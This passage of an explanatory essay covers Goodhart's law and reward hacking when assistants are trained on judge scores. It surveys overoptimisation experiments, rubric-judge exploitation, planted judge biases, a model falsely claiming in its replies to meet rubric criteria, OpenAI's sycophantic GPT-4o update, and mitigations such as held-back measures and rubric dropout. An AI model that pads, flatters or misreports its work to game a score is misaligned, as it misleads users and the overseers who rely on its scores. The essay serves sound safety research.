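| A vague hint | 49 per cent | 0.6 | 0.48 |
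| A string of questions and no hint | 2 per cent | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Each score is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, which the third answer has a lot of. Across the answers the model ordinarily gives, score and quality correlate at 0.88. That is higher than the 0.71 correlation between Chatbot Arena ratings and useful advice, and most people would call a score with that correlation well validated.

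Now let the model draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score. This simple form of optimisation is called best-of-n sampling.

| Answers drawn | Chance of ending with the worst one | Average score | Average quality | Correlation of score and quality among the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 per cent | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 8 per cent | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 18 per cent | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.87 |
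| 35 | 51 per cent | 0.63 | 0.65 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 87 per cent | 0.64 | 0.47 | −1.00 |

Each answer has the same score in every row. At first, most of the variation comes from the difference between the two hints, which the score ranks correctly. Selection soon removes the vague hint, leaving only the comparison that the score ranks incorrectly. The correlation of 0.88 therefore depended on the mix of answers, and optimising against the score changes that mix. A little optimisation still helped, since quality peaked at four draws.

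Training has much the same effect as repeated draws. In Gans's model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and average quality approaches 0.4 as the pressure increases. Gans proves that the same training could never lower average quality if the score were identical to quality.

A rarer flaw is harder to catch. If the model gives the bad answer only once in a thousand times, the correlation between score and quality rises to 0.99, and a validation sample of 200 answers has an 82 per cent chance of containing no bad answers. Enough optimisation still leads the model to the bad answer, though it takes more than when the flaw is less rare.

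### Four ways to lose a correlation

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical patterns usually break down when someone starts using them to control things, which is now called Goodhart's law. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) adopts their classification.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Every score contains some error, so the highest-scoring replies owe their scores partly to quality and partly to luck. The average of the three teachers' marks had a reliability of 0.75. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, a reply marked two points above average can be expected to be only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points better than average. Replies with higher marks are still better on average, and the team can correct for the overestimate once it knows the reliability.

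Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the score tracked the goal. Among ordinary replies, shorter hints may well teach more, because pupils read them. But a model trained on a judge that scores short hints higher may end up answering the girl with the single word "brackets". *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes sharply.

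Causal Goodhart happens when a score is correlated with quality but neither causes the other. A judge that has learned the teachers' preference for closing questions will score careful tutors correctly, because they tend to ask them, but training can add the same questions to poor hints. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which changing only a model's prompt raised the score for how well its explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because the explanations copied the expected vocabulary. The model became no more precise at finding the defects it was supposed to find.

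*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as adversaries attempting to game the chosen proxy, here the score. For example, if a group of schools announces that it will buy whichever assistant scores highest with a published judge, a seller can test which closing phrases earn a mark for "leaves the pupil a manageable step" and add one to every reply.

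*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every reply still ranks replies exactly by quality, so selecting by it can't make them worse. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Errors matter when they favour particular kinds of reply, and an average error rate doesn't show whether they do.

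### When more optimisation is useless and when it does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separated a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out when each occurs. They write the score as

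M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal (here, the quality of a reply) and ξ is the error. To represent ever harder optimisation, they consider only replies whose score exceeds a bar m, and then raise the bar without limit.

If G and ξ both follow bell curves, average quality above a high bar is roughly

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance. With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, this gives 0.75m, the same discount as with the teachers' marks. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Among the top-scoring replies the score hardly tracks quality any more, so it is no use for ranking them, but average quality keeps rising with the bar. It would fall only if a + c were negative, and then score and quality would have a negative correlation from the outset, which any validation study should notice. So for bell-shaped quality and errors,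 a score that passed validation never turns harmful, however hard anyone optimises.

Training a model to raise its score can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high score must come from extremely high quality or a very large error, and if the errors have a heavier tail than quality does, the cause is nearly always an error. If the errors are unrelated to quality, further optimisation selects for error and leaves quality about the same. If the largest errors occur on the worst replies, further optimisation lowers quality. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, average quality shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where m is the bar and b now describes the tail of the errors. With b = 3, doubling the bar cuts average quality to a quarter. With Gans's three answers, quality likewise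 ends at its lowest possible value.

Nobody knows how often real scores have heavy-tailed errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of this. Helpfulness scores plausibly have such errors. The quality of a hint on expanding a bracket is limited, but a reply can keep adding headings, questions and reassurance almost indefinitely, so a score that credits those things can rise further through error than through quality.

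*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that the harmful form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It concludes that developers need a limit on optimisation in principle. The example of the one-in-a-thousand answer supports the claim about the breaking point, because a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show where quality will start to fall. The claim about the default is a judgement that will stay unsettled until someone measures the errors.

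### The first measurements

By 2022, developers had often seen quality fall while a reward model's score rose, but human judgments were too expensive for anyone to track how quality changed along the way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which picked the better reply in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They then optimised an assistant against a proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

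The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the assistant's replies had moved from those of the original model, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

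- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, the usual way of training on a reward.

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

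Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise any faster. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in gold score, since it only shrinks gains. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of Goodhart effect must be involved, and they use answer length as an example of the causal kind.

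The main caveat is that this experiment measured "true" quality with another model's score. A fall in the gold score shows that the proxy's scores no longer track the gold model's, but people might not have found the replies worse. The gold model's scores may also have been wrong, since these replies were unlike those it was trained on. And since all the reward models came from the same GPT-3 family, training could have exploited errors they shared without lowering the gold score.

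Later work has extended the result, mostly with the same caveat. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality also declines under direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation adds no gain and risks a decline.

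*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, compares a model's accuracy before and after training on a proxy reward, using 320 questions it had not trained on. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon. The decline began early in training. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy fell from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.33 at step 45 while the proxy reward rose. The size of the decline probably reflects this particular reward as much as reward training in general, but another model's preferences can't explain it, because the answers were judged on correctness.

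### Training against a rubric

Rubrics should be harder to exploit than a single overall score, since each criterion states what earns a point. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose scoring formula is described in the section on instruments, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge marked each reply against a rubric for that question, and the marks were the reward. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the replies with the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

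The researchers wanted to know how much of what the model learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

where w is the weight of a criterion, N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and J is 1 if the whole panel says the reply doesn't meet it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 26 points' worth, the rate is 65 per cent. The measure is conservative, because one dissenting panel member is enough to make a credit count as genuine.

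| | Weak judge, first check to last | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39 to 65 per cent | 15 to 21 per cent |
| Science | 63 to 75 per cent | 19 to 28 per cent |

With the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend. With the weak judge, most of the new credits were mistakes by the end, although that judge had agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria when the researchers tested it on the untrained model's replies. This is probably because, once the model has learned to meet the criteria it can really meet, a growing share of the remaining credits are ones the judge gives in error. The rise with the weak judge was about the same when the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

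Training against the weak judge still improved the model's replies somewhat. The panel's scores for the medical replies rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 but lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to it.

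The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the reply only implied, and accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific point. On the bracket problem, a judge might give a reply credit for "shows that the 3 multiplies both terms" when it only mentions brackets. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

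### A better judge and a worse answer

An accurate judge can only apply the rubric it has, so Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the rubrics. They had the panel compare replies from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model on 500 questions. The same panel members did this both with and without the rubrics. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Neither method ended in a tie on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it did not.

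In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model improved only on completeness, and the researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. Across 12,956 criteria, they found that 90.2 per cent of the weight goes to things a reply should include, such as a fact, a warning or a certain style. Only 8.6 per cent goes to avoiding errors and unwanted content. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can list every way a reply can be wrong or long-winded. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the replies met rose from 27.6 to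 42.5 per cent, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer replies contain more claims, so a patient who reads the whole reply sees more false ones. When the researchers followed the same questions through training, replies that met more of the "include" criteria made more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01). The model seems to have raised its score by saying more at roughly the same level of accuracy.

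Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is correlational. Nobody has yet retrained the model on rubrics with more weight on avoiding errors to see whether the decline goes away. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much another run would differ. Every verdict comes from a model. The panel agrees well with human graders on single criteria, but that is weaker evidence about its overall judgments, and its members may miss the same things.

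In the comparison without rubrics, the panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate reply. This is one sensible view of medical advice, but it counts against the kind of reply that the rubrics encourage. Part of the gap between 85.8 and 78.4 per cent therefore comes from a difference between two written definitions of a good answer. The ratings by dimension are more informative, because a drop of nearly three points in conciseness is hard to attribute to an instruction about facts.

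In medicine, overall quality fell about half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, and in science the decline shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. The trained model's medical replies to HealthBench questions also lost much less, 0.24 points overall. HealthBench's greater weight on avoiding faults (22.5 per cent) can't explain this smaller loss, because the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases.

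### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a judge's biases the model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. The reward was a judge's rubric score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the reply itself, and a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, for a total of eight runs.

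In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the judge's bias, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This did not happen with blessings in the instruction-following task or the special layout in the medical task. The researchers suspect that the model produced these features too rarely in those tasks for training to reinforce them. Training with a biased judge therefore does not always teach a model to exploit the bias, at least in runs of this length.

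Within each dataset, the model always began to exploit a feature earlier if the feature was more strongly associated with real success. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature appears more often in replies that complete the task than in replies that fail. The model began to exploit features with a ratio near or above 1 between steps 68 and 116. Praise for its own reply had a ratio of about 0.55, and the model began to exploit it only at around step 470.

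This is causal Goodhart in a predictable order, and it makes validation harder. Training first picks up the features that already accompany good replies. These are also the hardest to spot as errors, because they make the judge look accurate. The homework judge gives higher scores to replies that end with a question, and this feature would be an early candidate because good tutors do end with questions.

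Models trained with biased judges did worse on HealthBench than the model trained with an unbiased judge. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training with the unbiased judge raised the score to 47.4. Training with a judge that had a planted bias toward certain words raised it only to 44.4, and a bias toward blessings raised it to 43.2. A bias toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares replies to general requests, the model that had learned self-praise in the instruction-following task scored 10.5, while the one trained with the unbiased judge scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator favors some of the habits the models learned in training. A team that checked its trained assistant with a second LLM judge could be misled in the same way.

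These runs exaggerate the pressure, because a bonus of 0.5 is large when an ordinary mark above 0.5 counts as completing the task. The researchers got the same ordering of early and late starts with a bonus of 0.3, but a real judge's bias may be weaker and vary from question to question.

### Three explanations for a score that stops working

Suppose the homework team trains Version B, and the judge's average mark rises from 3.0 to 3.7, but the pupils do no better on the quiz. The judge may be unreliable outside the range where it was checked, the definition may always have been incomplete, or the construct may have shifted because pupils have adapted. Marks from the teachers help to tell these apart. If the teachers give the new replies only 3.1, most of the gain comes from the judge's mistakes. If they also give 3.7, the replies meet the definition, which must have omitted something pupils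 need, such as wording they can follow. If the new replies help pupils who have never used the assistant but not those who have used it for a year and now type "ok, next" after every hint, the pupils have changed.

The experiments best support the explanation that the instrument fails. Gao and colleagues traced this failure with one model imitating another, and Wang and colleagues produced it on purpose. The weak medical judge also showed it, crediting more and more criteria that the panel rejected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes reward hacking as the breakdown of a relationship between a score and independent judgments that held on a fixed set of examples. The phrase "outside the range" can be misleading, however, because the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs made the same kinds of mistake from the first check to the last. Training made replies that trigger those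 mistakes common, so examining the judge carefully before training could have shown what would go wrong, though not how often.

The evidence for an incomplete definition is good but narrower. It comes mainly from the result with the strong judge, which depends on LLM judges whose instructions favoured short, accurate replies. The gap in the rubrics did little harm before training. The untrained model wrote about 2,000 characters and scored 5.71 out of 7 for conciseness, so a rubric that hardly mentions padding could still rank its replies sensibly. The gap became harmful once the model could gain marks by padding. Both explanations can hold at once, since even the strong judge gave 15 to 21 per cent of its new medical credits in error. The homework team's definition omits the pupil's time and comfort. This made little difference when comparing two finished versions, but it could matter a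 lot after training.

None of these experiments had users, so none of them can show that the construct shifts. Maier and colleagues discuss performativity, the general problem of a model changing the environment it learns from, but leave it out of their argument because the results are still too preliminary. METR's second trial comes closer, since developers had changed how they worked and this made "time on a task" a poor measure, but the meaning of "faster" stayed the same. Likewise, a pupil who skips past hints has changed which replies help her, but helping her still means bringing her closer to solving problems alone. The meaning would shift only if she, her parents or her school came to want something else from the assistant. Nguyen argues that a similar change happened to law school applicants when rankings replaced their own reasons for choosing. To test for such a shift, researchers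 would have to keep one version of an assistant unchanged for a year or more and ask the same people at intervals what they want from it.

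## Keeping a measure usable while training on it

Developers can train only on imperfect scores, so they need ways to notice when a score stops tracking helpfulness. Two releases from April 2025 show what can happen without such checks, and the organisations involved have published accounts of both.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release.

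OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of the model's memory of past chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The votes probably added to the flattery, since users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

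Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test sets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared their votes, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model at length said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured flattery, although the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the staff's concerns. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

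OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It is adding tests for flattery and giving more weight to what its testers notice.

OpenAI's written definition of good behaviour covered the problem, so the fault was in the measure, which underrepresented the construct. The A/B test couldn't make up for this because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences, and the model had just been trained on those ratings. Campbell and Fiske's warning about measures that share a method applies here, since a model that has learned to please the users who rate it will also do well in a test that counts their ratings.

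The case is weaker evidence on other points. OpenAI released all the changes together and calls its explanation an early assessment, so it's unclear how much the votes contributed. It published no scores from the training run, so outsiders can't tell when the reward stopped tracking the quality of the replies. Testers' unease is a good reason to investigate, but its reliability as a measure is unknown because OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine.

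### The Maverick that voters saw

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Elo score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, the public voting site also known as Chatbot Arena. That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version's replies were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons.

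On 8 April the site released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

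This is a validity error because the score described one model, and readers would naturally take it as evidence about another. Even a perfect measure of helpfulness would not have supported that inference.

The case is weaker evidence that voters reward style over substance than is often claimed. Nobody measured whether the people who voted for the experimental version were worse off with its answers, and the two versions may have differed in more than style. The fall of thirty places may also reflect only a small difference in score, because models on the site often score close together.

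The site has a tool for separating style from content, which adds terms for a reply's length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. This correction moved the experimental Maverick from second to fifth. Arena, the site's operator, then added terms for the number of emojis and for tone, which a language model classified. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Correcting for all of these features lowered the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 and raised Claude-3.7.

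Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational, so if cheerful replies also tend to be better, the correction removes some real quality along with the cheerfulness. Users also sometimes ask for a particular tone. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Such a correction can also cover only the features someone has thought to list.

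### A second measure, held back from training

A team that trains on a score should also keep a separate measure, built by a different method, that it never trains on. The homework team trains Version B on an LLM judge's marks. Another LLM judge with the same instructions would catch some of the first one's mistakes, but would miss everything the instructions leave out. The teachers would catch more, but they also mark replies, not learning. A later test taken without the assistant has the least in common with the judge, but it is slow and expensive. The team can therefore have a stronger judge check the replies every few hours, ask the teachers to mark a sample at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and run the test on only a handful of checkpoints.

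In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used periodic grading by a stronger judge to detect a decline that the training judge's scores didn't show. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a different set of questions with physician-written rubrics. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to grade every answer during training. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent.

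The size of the gap between two judges means little, since one may be stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore look for the moment when the two scores start moving in opposite directions, which a fixed difference in strictness can't produce. A change in the stronger judge's own errors during training could still produce it. But they also examined the answers and found that late in training these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which makes that explanation less likely.

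The team should set a stopping rule before training starts. People who have watched a score climb for weeks can easily find reasons to trust it, and OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts only after it had seen good results. A simple rule is to stop after three checks in a row without a new best on the held-back measure, then go back to the best checkpoint. In the medical run, this rule would have ended training by step 300 instead of step 600.

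The team must also repeat its earlier checks on the trained model's replies, because it validated the judge on an untrained model's replies. The weak medical judge had done well on that kind of check too. The team could take 200 replies from the latest checkpoint, 100 chosen at random and 100 where the judge's mark rose most. It can use the random replies to estimate how large the judge's average error has become, and the others are the best place to look for tricks. The teachers should mark these replies mixed in with older ones, without knowing which are which, and some replies should be repeated to test the teachers' consistency.

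If these checks reveal a failure that the definition doesn't cover, the team has to change the definition. They should then re-mark the saved replies from earlier checkpoints under the new version. Otherwise a fall in the score could mean either that the assistant got worse or that the marking got stricter.

### Reading the relation between two scores

One way to track two scores is to compute their correlation over a moving window of recent replies. *Better Call Reward* does this for a legal model trained on a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The researchers separately recorded whether each answer was right. The reward climbed steadily, but its rolling correlation with correctness stayed near zero for the whole run and ended at −0.020. The reward had never tracked correctness, which a check before training would also have shown.

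The correlation can fall even while quality keeps rising, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case. It also falls when a model's replies have all become similar, because there is little variation left to correlate. The team therefore needs to watch the average of the held-back measure too, and stop training when that average falls.

*Better Call Reward* offers a second statistic for this, called the regret gap:

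regret gap = (gain in training reward) − α × (gain in true reward).

The factor α converts one scale into the other. The researchers estimate it from the first tenth of training, assuming that both rewards rise together during that period. The gap ended at about 1.1, so by this estimate the model had gained about 1.1 units of reward without a matching gain in correctness. The assumption is doubtful in this run because the two rewards were hardly related from the start.

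Neither statistic explains a failure. The legal model's accuracy fell because the share of replies that stated an answer dropped from 90 to 11 per cent, though the fall could be mistaken for lost legal knowledge. The reward favoured longer replies, so they grew until they reached the length limit, which probably cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. The trained model was right on 66 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it did answer. Anyone trying to fix the reward would have had to read the replies to find this out.

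Both statistics also require a true reward, which most teams lack for open-ended questions. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute that needs no outside judge, the self-internalisation gap. They show the model being trained the rubric for a question and have it write ten replies. They then calculate how probable the same model finds each reply with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric.

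Suppose the homework assistant's replies have an average log-probability of −0.6 per token (a word or part of a word) when it can see the rubric and −0.9 when it can't. The gap is −0.3, so each token is typically only e^−0.3 = 74 per cent as likely without the rubric. The gap approaches zero as training teaches the model to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

In the four main training runs, this gap correlated between 0.91 and 0.97 with the score from the panel of three leading models. The timing is better evidence than these correlations, since any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate highly. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, and in every run it came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint every time, so it gave no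 reason to stop.

But the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, and the gap measures only how thoroughly the model has absorbed them. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although the panel mostly preferred the untrained model when it marked without the rubrics. A team relying on the gap would have seen no reason to stop training. The gap can therefore reveal a judge's mistakes but not a rubric's omissions, and its agreement with a reference that has the same omissions isn't evidence that it can detect them.

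### Making the training score harder to exploit

Yang and colleagues also tried to slow the decline itself. Their method, rubric dropout, leaves a random selection of each rubric's criteria out of the training reward and draws a new selection at every step. Within a step, all replies to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

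Suppose one homework reply leads the average reply by 4 points because of a single criterion, such as ending with a question, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the reward ignores half of the criteria at random, both replies lead by 2 points on average. The first reply's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The reward for broad quality therefore varies less and should be easier to learn in training. Yang and colleagues regard this as an intuition that motivates the method, and say they haven't established that it explains why the method works.

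Over training steps 400 to 600, randomly dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. Dropout rates between 30 and 50 per cent worked best, and at 60 per cent the medical score fell slightly below the score without dropout. The method is weaker when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout, dropping each one independently with a 50 per cent chance removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them half the time, and this gave better results.

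Dropout is less useful to a team that has a good held-back measure. Without dropout, the science model's best score during training was 67.5, ten points above what dropout preserved late in training, so stopping near that peak would have helped far more than dropout did. The best score with dropout was 69.8, but the researchers ran each condition only once, so the two-point difference may be noise. Dropout can reduce the effect of criteria that are easy to satisfy without substance, but it can't reward a quality that no criterion covers.

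Missing criteria need a different remedy. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs a rubric before training. One language model tries to write a bad reply that still gets full marks. If a separate quality judge confirms that the reply has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric until the reply loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In the paper's example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France requires only the answer Paris, so a reply that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until a revision adds a criterion that catches the error.

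In nine sets of paired replies where one reply was known to be better, the repaired rubrics favoured the better reply 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. The figure was 71.7 per cent when a model only described possible defects and did not write an actual bad reply. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods, though an LLM judged those comparisons.

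The method finds only defects that the attacking model can generate and the quality judge can detect, and any mistake by the judge ends up in the rubric. For the homework assistant, the attacker would probably generate a reply that ends in an unanswerable question. The method would be much less likely to reveal that pupils stop trying after the third hint, because this appears only when pupils use the assistant.

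A judge can also wrongly give credit for what a reply claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models trained first on example answers and then with rubric rewards on science questions. One reply earned full marks after claiming to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric's criteria. Late in training, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of replies. When the same judge marked the flagged replies again, with an instruction to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, the average score over all replies fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

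A second model had prepared for the same training by having a stronger model, which could see the rubric, continue its drafts, and learning to imitate those continuations word by word. Only 1.7 per cent of the second model's replies contained such phrases, and regrading barely changed its score (0.894 to 0.889). The two models had seemed almost equally good before the regrading, and one sentence in the judge's instructions was enough to separate them. This makes regrading the easiest repair, but someone first had to read the replies and notice the trick. Regrading does not fix tricks that nobody has noticed, or a poor rubric.

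Known outcomes can improve a judge more generally. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a judge's rubric to match records of tasks whose success or failure was known. On new tasks from a customer-service benchmark, the judge passed 11.5 per cent of the failures instead of 17.3 per cent. This was a difference of three cases, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The homework team could revise its judge's rubric in the same way, using replies whose later test results it knows. Those results would then influence the training score, so the team would need new ones for its held-back measure.

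### When the checks become targets

If a team releases only models that do well on the held-back measure, it is optimising for that measure too, and Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to the judge. Arena's leaderboard began as a way to check models that companies had built for other reasons, and by 2025 at least one company was tuning an entry for it.

The objection is right, but choosing checkpoints with a held-back measure puts far less pressure on it than training would. In the legal run, training used about 15,000 marks, each of which nudged the model towards whatever the reward favoured. A team that uses the held-back measure to pick the best of five checkpoints makes one choice, which can carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits of information about the measure's quirks into the released model. The pressure adds up over repeated choices, though, and a team that makes one every week for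 a year could pass on up to 120 bits. It also adds up on a public leaderboard, where many companies submit entries and study the same results.

A held-back measure becomes less reliable the more a team uses it. The team can slow this by deciding in advance how often to look at the measure, changing the questions regularly, and keeping one final test to use only once, after choosing a model. Reading replies and asking experienced testers for their impressions also helps, because those impressions are hard to train against automatically. If testers can block a release, though, developers will gradually learn what those testers like.

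The danger also depends on how close the measure is to the goal. An assistant tuned to please style-conscious voters can end up adding emojis. It would be hard to improve how pupils do on unfamiliar problems, weeks later and without help, except by teaching them. In the limiting case, where the score is identical to quality, Gans proves that training can't lower quality. Teams therefore have a reason to spend money on outcome measures, even though they can afford few of them.

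### Five checkpoints of the homework assistant

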